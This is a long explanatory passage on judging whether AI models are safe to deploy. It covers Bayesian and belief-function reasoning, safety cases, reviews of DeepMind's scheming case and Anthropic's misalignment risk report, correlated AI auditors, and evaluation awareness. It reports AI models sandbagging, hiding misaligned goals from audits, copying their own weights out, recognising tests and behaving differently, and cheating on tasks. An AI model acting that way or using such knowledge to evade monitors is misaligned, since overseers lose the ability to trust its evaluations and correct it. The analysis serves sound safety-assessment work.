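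After 69 million clean miles with one version of the software, an assessor who is 99% sure that the next version is no worse needs another 19 million miles with the new one, while an assessor who is only 80% sure needs 170 million. A developer that reuses an audit of an earlier model should therefore say how sure it is that the update made nothing worse.

Conservative inference still relies on a model of how failures occur. In *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, Salako and Muhammad (2025) report that even small departures from independence between tests can change the results significantly. A staged release can provide more realistic evidence. In *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety based on past safe operation*, Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022) propose keeping early use small enough to contain the risk and expanding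 it as safe operation builds confidence.

### Subjective priors, invented likelihoods and false precision

Priors are subjective, and when failures are rare, there may never be enough data to bring people with different priors into agreement. After the same clean audit, the assistant's probability of completing a million sessions without a severe act is 0.3% under the ignorance prior and 99.5% under the prior that allows only two failure rates, zero and 1 in 1,000.

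Littlewood and Strigini accept that the method is subjective, but reply that people rarely have no prior belief at all. Anyone who releases a model after a clean audit has relied on a prior belief, even if they didn't write it down. The developer can also publish the likelihood ratio separately, so that readers can apply their own priors. With the ratio of 0.24 from the recognition example, priors of 1%, 10% and 50% lead to posteriors of 0.24%, 2.6% and 19%. Disagreement over which of these priors is right doesn't matter if all three posteriors would lead to the same deployment decision.

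Invented likelihoods are a harder problem. The audit's ratio was calculated from a count and a stated model, but no data supported the 0.45 and 0.90 used for the expert reviewers. Positive controls can help estimate figures like the 0.45. Figures like the 0.90 are harder to measure, as Kaur admits, because this requires models known to be acceptable. Without such data, the developer should give a range for the ratio. If the range includes 1, the result should not count as evidence of safety.

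A posterior of 0.55% also looks far more exact than it is, since one extra assumption raised it to 2.6%. The usual remedy, called robust Bayesian analysis, is to vary the inputs and report the range of results. If the prior is between 5% and 20%, and the chance of recognition is between 10% and 40%, the posterior after the audit is between 0.8% and 9.7%. That range may be too wide to settle the decision, but varying the inputs shows the developer which ones to investigate. The minimum rule and the average would not have shown that the chance of recognition matters.

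### Dempster–Shafer belief functions

Some people object to dividing 100% between "dangerous" and "safe" when the evidence supports neither. *Dempster–Shafer theory* lets a source leave part of its support uncommitted instead. Srivastava and Sah accept it as another way to express confidence, provided that the stated confidence matches observed frequencies where these can be checked, and that an outsider can trace how the evidence led to it.

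Each source has a total *mass* of 1, which is divided among sets of possibilities. Suppose the developer assigns 0.6 of the audit's mass to "safe" and 0.4 to "safe or dangerous", the share of the evidence that doesn't distinguish between the two. The *belief* in danger is the mass assigned to "dangerous" alone, which is 0. The *plausibility* of danger is the total mass of all sets that include "dangerous", which is 0.4.

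Dempster's rule combines two independent sources by multiplying their masses in pairs and assigning each product to whatever the two sets have in common. It discards the products of contradictory pairs and scales up the rest to total 1. Suppose expert reviewers assign 0.5 to "safe", 0.2 to "dangerous" and 0.3 to "safe or dangerous", while the other source assigns 0.6 to "safe" and 0.4 to "safe or dangerous". The only contradictory pair is the reviewers' "dangerous" and the other source's "safe", whose product is 0.12. After rescaling, the belief in danger is 0.09 and its plausibility is 0.23. The difference is the mass that remains uncommitted.

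The computer scientist Lotfi Zadeh found a case in which Dempster's rule gives an absurd answer. Suppose two reviewers are trying to explain why a model deleted some files. The first assigns 0.9 to deliberate sabotage and 0.1 to an ambiguous instruction. The second assigns 0.9 to a software fault and 0.1 to an ambiguous instruction. The rule discards 0.99 of the combined mass because it is contradictory. The remaining 0.01 all supports the ambiguous instruction, which becomes certain even though both reviewers thought it unlikely. The result would be the same if each had assigned it only 0.001.

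Defenders of the rule blame the inputs, because each reviewer assigned zero to the other's favourite explanation. If both reviewers were entirely reliable, the ambiguous instruction would be the only possibility left. The usual remedy is to *discount* each source by moving some of its mass to "any of the three". If the developer moves a tenth of each reviewer's mass, sabotage and a software fault get 0.41 each, the ambiguous instruction gets 0.13, and 0.05 remains uncommitted. *Infinite classes of counter-examples to the Dempster's rule of combination* objects that both sources may be equally reliable, and that no theory determines in advance when to distrust the rule's answer.

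Other researchers changed the rule. *Adaptative combination rule and proportional conflict redistribution rule for information fusion* compares alternatives on Zadeh's example. Ronald Yager's rule assigns the contradictory 0.99 to "any of the three". Didier Dubois and Henri Prade's rule assigns 0.81 to "sabotage or a software fault", which preserves more of what the reviewers reported. *General combination rules for qualitative and quantitative beliefs* (2009) explains that Philippe Smets took the contradiction as a sign that the true explanation might not be on the list.

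A range of Bayesian posteriors can also express ignorance in a deployment judgment, and its inputs have a clearer meaning because each is the probability of a result under a stated hypothesis. Neither method can make up for reviewers who contradict each other almost completely, so the developer should find out why they disagree before combining their opinions by any rule.

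## Building a structured argument: safety cases and risk reports

A safety case must state each claim, the evidence for it, and the reason for thinking that the evidence is enough, so a reader can accept one part and reject another. If two reviewers disagree about a model, the developer can see which step of the reasoning they disagree on. A posterior probability or an average does not record those steps. A safety case can also include evidence that has no number, such as an explanation of why users cannot switch off a safeguard.

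According to Feakins and colleagues, Britain formally introduced safety cases for its nuclear industry in 1965. Engineers have since adopted them for cars, healthcare and high-rise buildings, and AI researchers began seriously adapting them in 2024.

### The parts of a safety case

Engineers usually draw a safety case as a tree, with the *top claim* at the top and the evidence at the bottom. Two notations are common. In *Claims, Arguments, Evidence* (CAE), a claim is a statement that is either true or false, and an argument explains why the claims or evidence beneath a claim are enough to establish it. *Goal Structuring Notation* (GSN) has much the same parts under different names, with separate symbols for context and assumptions.

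| Role | CAE | GSN | In the invented example |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the author wants to establish | Claim | Goal | Misuse is unlikely to lead to large-scale harm |
| Why the support is enough | Argument | Strategy, with a justification | Every request for dangerous help has to pass the safeguards |
| What supports it | Evidence | Solution | 2% of attacks on the safeguards succeeded |
| Conditions it depends on | Part of the claim or argument | Context or assumption | The model runs only on the developer's servers |

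Authors often leave out the argument that connects the evidence to the claim. Feakins and colleagues found a published CAE diagram in which the claim that an AI system poses no risk of novel cyberattacks rests directly on evidence. A reader can see what the testers found, but not why those results would rule out every such attack.

The invented developer's top claim is that releasing this version to any adult for one year, with its safeguards on, keeps the risk of both specified harms acceptably low. The argument needs a subclaim for each of the four pathways, and a fifth that no other pathway has been missed, since a missed one could make the risk unacceptable even if these four are safe.

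| Subclaim | Evidence | A reason to doubt it |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse is unlikely to lead to large-scale harm | Proxy-task trial; attacks on safeguards | Real attackers may be more persistent than the testers |
| Unauthorised actions are unlikely to do so | Clean audit; 12 breaches in 400 scenarios | The assistant may have recognised the audit |
| False reports are unlikely to do so | Honesty score of 0.90 | The test may not have included critical tasks |
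| Long conversations are unlikely to lead to a user's death or serious injury | None | Nobody has tested this |
| No other pathway adds much risk | The developer's fault tree | The analysts may have missed one |

The fourth subclaim has no support, which GSN shows with a small diamond under the undeveloped goal. The case is incomplete, however good the other evidence is, until the developer finds evidence for it or narrows the top claim.

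The doubts in the last column are defeaters, which can undermine a claim, an inference or the evidence. A missed pathway would make the fifth subclaim false. If the assistant recognised the audit, we could not infer from the 3,000 clean sessions how it behaves in real use. An error in grading the sessions would make the evidence itself unreliable. An author can answer a defeater with new evidence, by changing the system, or by making a weaker claim. The author can also accept it openly as a *residual doubt* and explain why it is tolerable.

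Someone who writes a safety case to justify a decision already made will tend to find evidence that supports it. Safety engineers call the result "paper safety". Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, has objected that safety cases harm developers' thinking, and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence instead. Feakins and colleagues reply that in established practice, engineers use the case to collect evidence about risk, from the start of development until the system is retired. They point out that an aircraft engine is safe to fly because of many design decisions, not just because it passed its tests. Most published cases for AI start after training, when the only evidence left to gather is how the finished model behaves. Greenblatt's objection therefore applies more strongly to these cases than to the older practice.

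### Carrying confidence up the tree

Nobody is certain of every claim at the bottom of an argument tree, and safety engineers disagree about whether to quantify that uncertainty and use it to calculate confidence in the claim at the top.

The calculation looks simple because it uses the same formulas as for parts in series and in parallel. Suppose the developer has tested the assistant's effect on vulnerable users and is now 95% confident in each of the five subclaims. The subclaims work like parts in series, so if the doubts about them are independent, the developer's confidence in the top claim is 0.95^5, or about 77%. Separate arguments for one claim work like parts in parallel and raise confidence in that claim.

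One problem is that the answer depends on how finely the author divides the claims. Suppose a more careful author splits each of the five claims into four smaller ones and again assigns 95% to each. The product of the twenty figures is 36%, although neither the assistant nor the evidence has changed. To be consistent with the original figures, the author would have to assign about 98.7% to each smaller claim, but few people can tell 95% confidence from 98.7%.

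Using words instead of numbers leaves the same problem. Twenty claims that are each "very likely" do not add up to a "very likely" conclusion, and readers are less likely to notice this in words. Decision-makers also need some way to compare the risk with what they are prepared to tolerate. Rough numbers help show which doubts matter most, as in Strigini's example of the argument with a 10% chance of being wrong, but the total calculated from them deserves less trust.

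Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby's *Assurance 2.0* method checks an argument's logic before putting numbers on confidence in it. It aims for what they call *indefeasible* confidence, meaning that no credible doubt remains that could change the conclusion. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* explains that assessing confidence is normally most valuable once reviewers have found the argument valid and its author has dealt with the defeaters, or doubts that could undermine it. Until then, a serious defeater acts much like a failed gate, because strong evidence elsewhere in the argument cannot offset it.

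Assurance 2.0 also calls for authors to name the *theories* behind their arguments. A theory explains why a method of assurance works and under what conditions. The theory behind the invented audit is statistical testing, which requires sessions that are independent and resemble real use. Reviewers can check those two conditions without deciding how confident they are in anything else.

The standard is very demanding for general-purpose AI because someone can nearly always raise a credible doubt. In practice, much depends on which doubts the developer may accept as residual and who makes that decision.

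### A review of DeepMind's scheming case

Six reviewers used Assurance 2.0 to assess Google DeepMind's argument about Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each spent about a day a week on it for three months, for a total of roughly four person-months. They first read the argument separately to avoid group-think, and they set out to show that the system was not safe. They had little contact with DeepMind and could not tell whether the company had used the argument to decide on deployment or had written it as research.

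DeepMind argues from two premises, that severe harm by scheming requires both exceptional stealth and at least basic situational awareness, and that the model lacks at least one of these abilities. A reader who thinks the first premise is 70% likely to be true cannot get more than 70% confidence from this argument, even with perfect evidence that the model lacks one of these abilities.

The reviewers used the CrowdStrike and Knight Capital accidents as counterexamples to the reasoning behind the first premise. To support that premise, DeepMind described the need for situational awareness as expert consensus and cited two papers. The reviewers thought these showed at most that such awareness comes in degrees and matters for safety, not that a "basic" level is the minimum for severe harm. For the claim that humans under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm, DeepMind cited "threat modelling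 and examples". The reviewers found only a short paragraph about the historical record of employee oversight, which they considered an intuitive analogy.

On the second premise, they asked whether DeepMind's results would be more likely if the model lacked the ability than if it had it. A likelihood ratio would express this as a number, but they graded the answers on a five-step scale from "strong confirmation" to "disconfirmation". They considered whether the tasks captured the ability, whether the model really did badly on them, and whether the results would carry over to deployment.

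| Ability | Support for its absence on DeepMind's tests | Support for its absence in deployment |
|---|---|---|
| Stealth at the level of the most skilled humans | Moderate | Weak |
| Basic situational awareness | Moderate | Weak |

The drop from moderate to weak comes from the last of those considerations. DeepMind observed behaviour on particular tasks but claimed that the model lacked a dangerous ability altogether.

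The reviewers published no likelihood ratios in their main analysis because the inputs would have been highly subjective and the evidence overlapped. The main disagreements were in any case about what the tests measured. The two members who did the weighing said it made them look at the evidence from different angles, but that "the outputs were not directly useful". They still recommend trying it if there is time. This is only two people's experience with one case, but it fits the more modest use of numbers to examine an argument.

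The team then wrote three *counter-cases*, which are structured arguments that the original case is inadequate. In the first, they argued that DeepMind had not ruled out *sandbagging*, meaning deliberate underperformance by the model, and that its stealth tests were less independent than their number suggested. In the second, they challenged the comparison between AI systems and human employees, because AI systems can act faster and on a larger scale, many copies can make the same mistake together, and the people checking them get tired or come to trust them too much. In the third, they pointed out that aviation and nuclear regulators never accept product testing alone and also require evidence about how an organisation develops and manages its systems.

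DeepMind had listed defeaters of its own and called them important, but it expected the case to hold for the near future. It did not estimate the residual risk or explain why that risk was acceptable. The reviewers would not accept residual risks on that basis.

The reviewers applied the standard for a high-stakes deployment decision, which is harsh if DeepMind meant the case as research, and they praised it as unusually explicit for a public justification. But the purpose of the case doesn't affect how well the tests support its claims, and "weak" support would not be enough for a decision about severe harm. The review was slow because the team had to reconstruct much of the missing information. They write that with closer contact, they could have rejected the case early and asked DeepMind for its risk analysis and a description of the system.

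### Eight claims about misalignment

The misalignment section of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report has most of the structure of a safety case. It covers the models Anthropic had by 15 July, chiefly Mythos 5 and a slightly more capable internal model called Model 2. The concern is that a model with powerful access inside an organisation could tamper with the organisation's systems or decisions in a way that makes a later catastrophe more likely. Anthropic describes eight pathways, including deliberately poor work on safety research, hidden code flaws that would help a future model, and a model copying itself to outside computers.

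The argument divides the total expected harm into parts. Claim 7 is that pathways outside the eight add little, and Claim 8 is that deliberately engineered misalignment adds little. The rest is harm through the eight pathways from three types of misalignment that arise on their own. *Known* misalignment is what Anthropic has already seen. The other two types are severe misalignment it might have missed. *Pervasive* misalignment would affect a model's behaviour across a wide range of situations, and *context-dependent* misalignment would affect it only in particular ones.

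For each type, the expected harm is a product of how probable the misalignment is, how much harm it would do if nothing stopped it, and how probable it is that mitigation fails. Anthropic rates the terms in words:

| Type of misalignment | Probability that it exists | Harm if nothing stops it | Probability that mitigation fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known | High, because Anthropic has observed it | Low (Claim 2) | Low (Claim 5) |
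| Unknown, severe and pervasive | Very low (Claim 3) | No rating | Somewhat low (Claim 6) |
| Unknown, severe and context-dependent | Low, jointly with the next term (Claim 4) | Low, jointly with the previous term (Claim 4) | Low (Claim 5) |

This division helps a reader see what each claim contributes. For example, known misalignment certainly exists, so its row depends entirely on the harm being limited and the mitigation working.

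But verbal ratings can't be multiplied until they are given numbers. Suppose "low" means 1% to 10%, "very low" means 0.1% to 1%, and "somewhat low" means 10% to 30%, with harm measured as a share of a full catastrophe and the missing rating set at 100%. The first and third rows then come to between 0.01% and 1% each, and the second to between 0.01% and 0.3%. The total is between 0.03%, which is below "very low", and 2.3%, which is within "low", so the ratings in the table do not determine which of the two words describes the overall risk.

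Claim 3, that severe pervasive misalignment is "very unlikely", has four subclaims. Anthropic considers such misalignment unlikely given its experience with earlier models and, separately, given its alignment assessment. It considers it "somewhat unlikely" given experiments with deliberately harmful training and, separately, given the way it trained these models. The conclusion is stronger than any of the four subclaims. Separate arguments for the same claim can justify a stronger conclusion, but only to the extent that they could not all be wrong for the same reason.

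Part of Claim 5 is a chain instead. Anthropic argues that a misaligned model would probably make many harmful attempts, that many of these would happen where they could be monitored, that monitoring would detect at least one, and that staff would then prevent the catastrophe. If each step has a 90% chance of holding given the ones before it, the chain has about a 66% chance of holding. This reasoning does not apply when a single attempt could cause irreversible harm, such as a model escaping with its own weights, and Anthropic makes a separate argument for those cases.

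Claim 1, that the models are unlikely to have strong *covert capabilities*, supports many of the others. Covert capabilities are the ability to undermine the oversight that Anthropic relies on. If a model could not hide misaligned behaviour, a clean record is good evidence that there was little of it, but if it could, the alignment assessment and the monitoring both lose much of their value.

An invented calculation shows how much can depend on such a claim. Suppose there is a 5% chance that Claim 1 is false. If it is true, severe pervasive misalignment has a probability of 0.5% and mitigation fails 20% of the time. If it is false, those probabilities rise to 5% and 80%. The probability of unmitigated misalignment is then about 0.3%, and two thirds of that comes from the 5% chance that Claim 1 is false. Further evidence for Claim 1 would therefore be more useful than another clean result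 that depends on Claim 1 being true. The first limitation Anthropic lists is that covert capabilities may be stronger than it believes.

### From "very low" to "low"

In February, Anthropic rated the risk of sabotage as "very low but not negligible". When it released Mythos Preview to selected organisations in April, it called the overall risk very low, "but higher than for previous models". By August, after the cybersecurity incidents, the rating was "low". Yet Anthropic said its arguments would probably still support "very low", according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026).

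It can be reasonable to give a worse rating than the argument supports, even though this looks inconsistent, because the argument might be wrong. The incidents had shown that some of Anthropic's expectations about its models were unreliable, and it is hard to say which claim in the tree should be weakened as a result. But a reader cannot check the size of an adjustment made outside the argument. Nothing in the eight claims explains why the right correction was one step rather than two or none.

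The argument itself had also changed since February. The earlier version made four general claims about Claude Opus 4.6, then the company's most capable model:

1. Anthropic's training was relatively unlikely to produce a model with dangerous, coherent, misaligned goals.
2. The alignment assessment had found no evidence of such goals.
3. The model was very unlikely to be able to hide them from that assessment.
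4. The model was too limited in hidden reasoning and long-term planning to do ambitious harm without the safeguards stopping it.

August's version gives known misalignment its own row and treats mitigation as a claim to defend for each type. It also relies less on claims of inability. None of the eight claims directly replaces the fourth February claim, although Anthropic still uses the models' limits to support its claim about context-dependent misalignment. Claims of inability tend to stop being true as models improve, so a developer that wants its safety case to outlast one model has good reason to rely on other claims. Much of Anthropic's argument now relies on its claim about covert capabilities, though, which is also a claim of inability.

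### What METR accepted and rejected

METR reviewed Anthropic's pilot report on sabotage risk in 2025, and an internal Anthropic team wrote a separate critique. According to *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case*, both groups disagreed with some details or framing but accepted that the risk was very low. The four reviews of 2026 followed a similar pattern.

| METR's review | Anthropic's rating | METR on the risk | METR on the argument |
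|---|---|---|---|
| March: sabotage by Opus 4.6 | Very low but not negligible | Agreed | Several subclaims weak |
| May: automated research, February report | Very low | Agreed | Evidence inadequate |
| October: misalignment, August report | Low | Agreed that it was low | Questioned the method |
| November: automated research, August report | Low | Agreed | Early warning threshold plausibly crossed |

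METR's March 2026 *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* scores each claim on whether Anthropic gave enough information, whether its reasoning was rigorous, and whether METR agreed. METR agreed with the overall conclusion despite finding significant problems with the reasoning. It accepted that five of the eight pathways contributed little risk and mostly accepted the same claim about the other three. It was "uncertain" about the claim that Opus 4.6 could not hide misaligned goals from the assessment.

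METR had two main complaints. First, the assessment relied heavily on artificial scenarios that the model might have recognised, and it had missed some minor misbehaviour, so it might have missed worse. Second, Anthropic's main evidence for the limits of the model's abilities was a small survey of its own employees. METR also noted that Anthropic never specified how much misaligned behaviour, or what kind, would count as evidence of dangerous goals. Without that standard, readers cannot tell what result would have made Anthropic reject its claim.

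Anthropic privately answered more than two dozen questions from METR, which dropped or downgraded several objections as a result. In one answer, Anthropic disclosed that its experiments on the model's ability to secretly complete harmful side tasks had flaws and had probably overstated that ability. This made METR a little less worried about the ability, but a little more inclined to expect undetected errors in Anthropic's other experiments.

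In its May review, the harshest of the four, METR found that Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 staff to argue that its models could not yet automate research. Anthropic then planned changes to the report, and METR updated its review to cover them. METR had also updated its March review to cover a revised version of Anthropic's argument. Both arguments developed through criticism, as safety engineers intend.

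Reviewers' access varied a great deal. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) describes the October review for METR as relatively lightweight. The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it made no redactions and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) says METR questioned the methodology but affirmed that the risk is low.

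For the November review, METR had extensive access to private data, but readers saw less of the reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the information could speed up other AI developers. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, along with a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. It adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. In March, by contrast, Anthropic had made only five redactions, and METR said the redacted material had little influence on its conclusions.

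A reader of the November review therefore has to rely largely on METR's judgement. That reliance may be justified, but it is closer to accepting an expert's testimony than to following a structured argument.

### Agreeing with a conclusion but not its argument

When a reviewer accepts a conclusion but rejects parts of its argument, what matters for a deployment judgment is where the agreement comes from.

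Some claims have several independent supports, so a reviewer can reject one and still find the rest sufficient. For example, METR was unsure whether Opus 4.6 could hide misaligned goals, but it could still accept the overall claim because it agreed that acting on those goals would be very difficult for the model.

At other times the reviewer supplies evidence missing from the developer's argument. METR had measured for itself how long a software task Opus 4.6 could complete. It also wrote that it would have been less confident if the model had not already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. This record is relevant to risk, but it did not exist when Anthropic decided to release the model. A developer deciding whether to release its next model can use the previous model's record only by arguing that the two models are alike. METR doubted a similar step in Anthropic's argument,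 because it thought the changes from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 might be too large for the older model's behaviour to give strong assurance about the newer one.

Five reviews in a row that criticise the argument but accept the low rating could also mean that the argument has little influence on the verdict. The risk may have been low throughout, and even a poor argument would then have led to the right rating. But the same record would appear if reviewers began by believing that current models are not catastrophic and needed very strong evidence to change their minds. Developers and reviewers could tell these explanations apart more easily if they wrote down before each review which findings would change the rating.

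A developer can also repair the argument when a reviewer rejects part of it. Suppose a reviewer of the invented assistant dismisses the clean audit because the assistant may have recognised it as a test, but still accepts that unauthorised actions are unlikely to cause large-scale harm. The reviewer's reason is that users have to confirm every payment and deletion. The developer should then replace the audit in that branch of the tree with the confirmation step, and include evidence that users read what they confirm. Without that evidence, the reviewer's agreement is only an opinion and the claim still lacks support.

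## Checking whether the results share a cause of failure

Additional tests provide less evidence if they can all fail for the same reason, which is called common-cause failure. In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, Knight and Leveson mention an aircraft that crashed because a single vibration affected all three parts of a system that engineers had triplicated for safety.

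Here, an evaluation fails when a dangerous model passes it. If one weakness could let a dangerous model pass five evaluations, passing all five may be little more evidence of safety than passing one.

### Twenty-seven versions of one program

Knight and Leveson's experiment, published in 1986, tested whether people who work separately make independent mistakes. Engineers had proposed *N-version programming*, in which several teams write the same program, the system runs every version, and the majority answer wins. If two versions each fail once in 1,000 uses, and their failures are independent, they will fail together only once in a million uses.

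Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. They worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss it with each other. Each program had to pass 200 random test cases to count as finished. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million more cases and checked their answers against those of a program that had already undergone several million tests.

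The programs were very reliable individually. Six never failed, and 23 of the 27 were right more than 99.9% of the time. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 of the million cases, about ten times the roughly 126 expected if their failures were independent. Eight programs failed together on two cases. One program from Virginia failed 323 times, and one from Irvine failed on all of the same cases. The Irvine program failed only 936 times in total, so if the two had failed independently, they would be expected to fail together less than once.

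About half of the faults involved two or more programs. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases because of rounding. The most experienced real-time programmer in the group made several of the same mistakes as the others. Knight and Leveson did not blame the specification, which an earlier experiment had helped to debug.

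The experiment covered one small program, and most of the programmers had little professional experience. Knight and Leveson concluded only that N-version systems may be less reliable than they would be if their versions failed independently. Supporters of the method replied that stricter development practices could restore independence, but a developer would need evidence of that for its own system. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) points out that language models can now write extra versions for little money, which makes the question practical again. If one model writes all the versions, they may have more faults in common than the students' programs did.

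### Some inputs are hard for everyone

Knight and Leveson suspected that some parts of the problem were harder than others. When they asked the programmers what had caused the most difficulty, the answers were surprisingly similar.

Dave Eckhardt and Larry Lee had published a theory of this effect in 1985. Let θ(x) be the probability that a randomly chosen programmer's version fails on input x. For a random input, one version fails with probability E[θ], the average difficulty. Two independently written versions both fail with probability:

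P(both fail) = E[θ<sup>2</sup>] = (E[θ])<sup>2</sup> + Var(θ)

The first term is what independence predicts. The second is the variance of the difficulty, which is positive whenever some inputs are harder than others. Versions can therefore fail together more often than independence predicts, even if their developers shared no code.

Suppose 1% of inputs are hard, each version fails on 10% of those, and no version fails on the rest. Each version then fails once in 1,000 uses. Two versions fail together once in 10,000 uses (0.01 × 0.10<sup>2</sup>), which is 100 times as often as they would if their failures were independent. Evaluators can have the same problem. For example, sabotage that looks like an honest mistake is hard for any reviewer to spot.

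Bev Littlewood and Douglas Miller extended the theory in 1989 to versions that come from two different development methods, A and B:

P(both fail) = E[θ<sub>A</sub>]E[θ<sub>B</sub>] + Cov(θ<sub>A</sub>, θ<sub>B</sub>)

The covariance is negative if inputs that are hard for one method tend to be easy for the other. The two versions then fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent, so choosing methods with different weaknesses can help.

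### The beta factor

Reliability engineers often use a simpler model based on the *beta factor*, β, which is the fraction of a component's failures that come from a cause it shares with the others.

Suppose a safety system has two channels that each fail once in 1,000 demands, and 10% of each channel's failures come from a cause that disables both. Both channels then fail from that cause once in 10,000 demands. Their other failures coincide by chance with a probability of about 0.0009<sup>2</sup>, which is less than one in a million. The total probability that both fail is about 0.000101, roughly 100 times the one in a million expected if all failures were independent. Adding the second channel therefore makes the system about ten times as reliable, instead of the thousand times that independent failures would allow.

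A third channel would barely help, because the shared cause would still disable all three once in 10,000 demands. In the hard-input example, two versions also fail together once in 10,000 uses, but a third version would make a joint failure ten times rarer. We therefore cannot tell from data on pairs how much a third channel, or a third reviewer, would add.

### How many opinions a panel gives

If *n* reviewers' errors all have the same correlation ρ with each other, the effective number of independent reviewers is:

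n<sub>eff</sub> = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

This equals *n* when the errors are independent and 1 when they are identical. As *n* grows, it approaches 1/ρ.

Developers often use language models to judge other models' answers. Guneet Kohli found in 2026 that nine such judges, from seven model families, provided the equivalent of roughly two independent votes. Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, calculate that this implies a correlation of about 0.44. By the formula above, adding more judges of the same kind could not raise the effective number of votes above 2.3. Using a judge from the same family as the model it judges is worse still. Gilda and Gilda would classify its ratings as self-assessment, because the two models share training data, biases and ways of failing.

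The correlation does not determine how many faults the whole panel would miss. For judges that each miss 10% of faults, Ghanem and Al-Bander calculate that all nine would miss about 4.6% of faults if they share a complete blind spot, but only 0.9% if difficulty varies smoothly from one fault to the next. With two judges, both explanations predict 4.9%. With three, the first predicts 4.7% and the second 3.2%.

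### When an AI agent audits another

Ghanem and Al-Bander apply the beta factor to AI agents that audit other agents. They grade an audit from 0 to 3 on each of three properties: how independent the people who control the auditor are, how few technical components the auditor shares with the agent it checks, and how hard it would be to falsify the records the auditor uses.

Suppose each agent misses a fault with probability p, and a share β of those misses comes from shared components. Then:

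P(both miss) = βp + (1 − βp)q<sup>2</sup>, where q = (p − βp) / (1 − βp)

Here q is the probability of missing a fault when no shared cause hides it. With p at 10%, the formula gives the share of the first agent's missed faults that the auditor would catch.

| What the auditor runs on | Assumed β | Share of missed faults it catches |
|---|---|---|
| Same model family and tools | 0.90 | 9.9% |
| Different version of the model, some shared tools | 0.70 | 29.0% |
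| Another vendor's model and tools | 0.46 | 50.9% |
| Models from several vendors, plus a fixed rule-based check | 0.05 | 85.9% |

An independent auditor would catch 90%. The 0.46 comes from Kohli's judges, who were grading text, not auditing. The 0.05 is the top of the expected range for diverse electronic systems in IEC 61508, an engineering standard. The other two values are not based on measurements.

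Someone also has to report the fault outside the team. Ghanem and Al-Bander assume that an internal team reports 60% of what it finds and an outside firm 90%. Of the missed faults that leave a usable record, an internal team with an auditor from the same model family would catch and report only 5.9%, and an outside firm with the same auditor 8.9%. An internal team with the most diverse auditor and tamper-proof records would catch and report 51.6%, or 30.6% if the rule-based check doesn't help with the hardest kinds of fault. On these assumptions, changing the auditor's technology helps far more than using an outside firm.

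They then compared rules for combining the three grades into one. For each of the 64 combinations of grades, they calculated the probability that the audit would catch and report the kind of fault it handles worst. They put this probability and each rule's score on a scale from 0 to 1 and counted how often the score was too high or too low.

| Rule | Overstates | Understates |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 92.2% | 4.7% |
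| Minimum | 26.6% | 23.4% |
| Product | 15.6% | 34.4% |
| Full marks or nothing | 0% | 35.9% |

An auditor might be appointed by a regulator and built on different technology, but have no records except logs that the agent's provider could rewrite. Its grades would be 3, 3 and 1, which give a mean of 0.78 on the common scale and a minimum and product of 0.33. Its true worst case is zero, because some faults leave no trace in such logs.

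The mean performs poorly partly because of how the model is designed. The probability of detection is a product, so one very low factor keeps it low whatever the others are, and 37 of the 64 combinations include a grade of zero. The comparison is a good argument against averaging when every part of an audit has to work, but it doesn't apply when a strong result can make up for a weak one.

The result also depends on assumed parameters. When Ghanem and Al-Bander let β vary by up to a factor of three between kinds of fault, the mean still overstated in 92.0% of cases, but the share rose to 31.1% for the minimum and 28.5% for the product. The internal team's 5.9% ranges from 2.0% to 15.7% under other plausible values. In the original comparison, the mean and the minimum ranked audits almost equally well, with rank correlations of 0.68 and 0.69. If people who review their own work report 20%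 of the faults found instead of none, the mean ranks audits better, with a correlation of 0.68 compared with 0.58 for the minimum. The model also doesn't penalize false alarms, so an auditor that flagged everything would score well.

### Evaluation awareness as a shared cause

If the model can recognise tests, the results of the alignment audit, the permission scenarios and the honesty test could all be unreliable, because each assumes that the model behaves as it would in real use.

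Britain's AISI warns in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that several properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening. In 96% of runs of one pre-release test, Anthropic's Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading its chain of thought. OpenAI acknowledges that each generation of its models is better at recognising tests, according to Gonzales's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026).

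Evaluators cannot rely on models to say when they recognize a test. In earlier tests by the institute, Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time but disclosed this in only 2.3% of interactions, as IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* reports. Anthropic has therefore looked for signs of this awareness inside its models. In 43% of audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, readings of the model's internal state linked awareness of a test to a specific choice, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, the blogger cheema (2026) objects that Anthropic says little about how large the effect was or whether it made the model look better or worse.

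Two experiments suggest that the effect can go in either direction. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, which reports tentative work done over a couple of days, peralice (2026) added one line to a task that tempted models to cheat. The line told them that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Fable 5.2's rate of cheating fell from 34% to 7%, while Fable 5.1's hardly changed (57% to 53%). Hsu and Arnesen (2026) found in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* that all six models they studied did worse in safety evaluations than in comparable real use. Telling the models that they were being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling them what was being tested did. Stating the correct objective and stating an incorrect one shifted their success rates in opposite directions.

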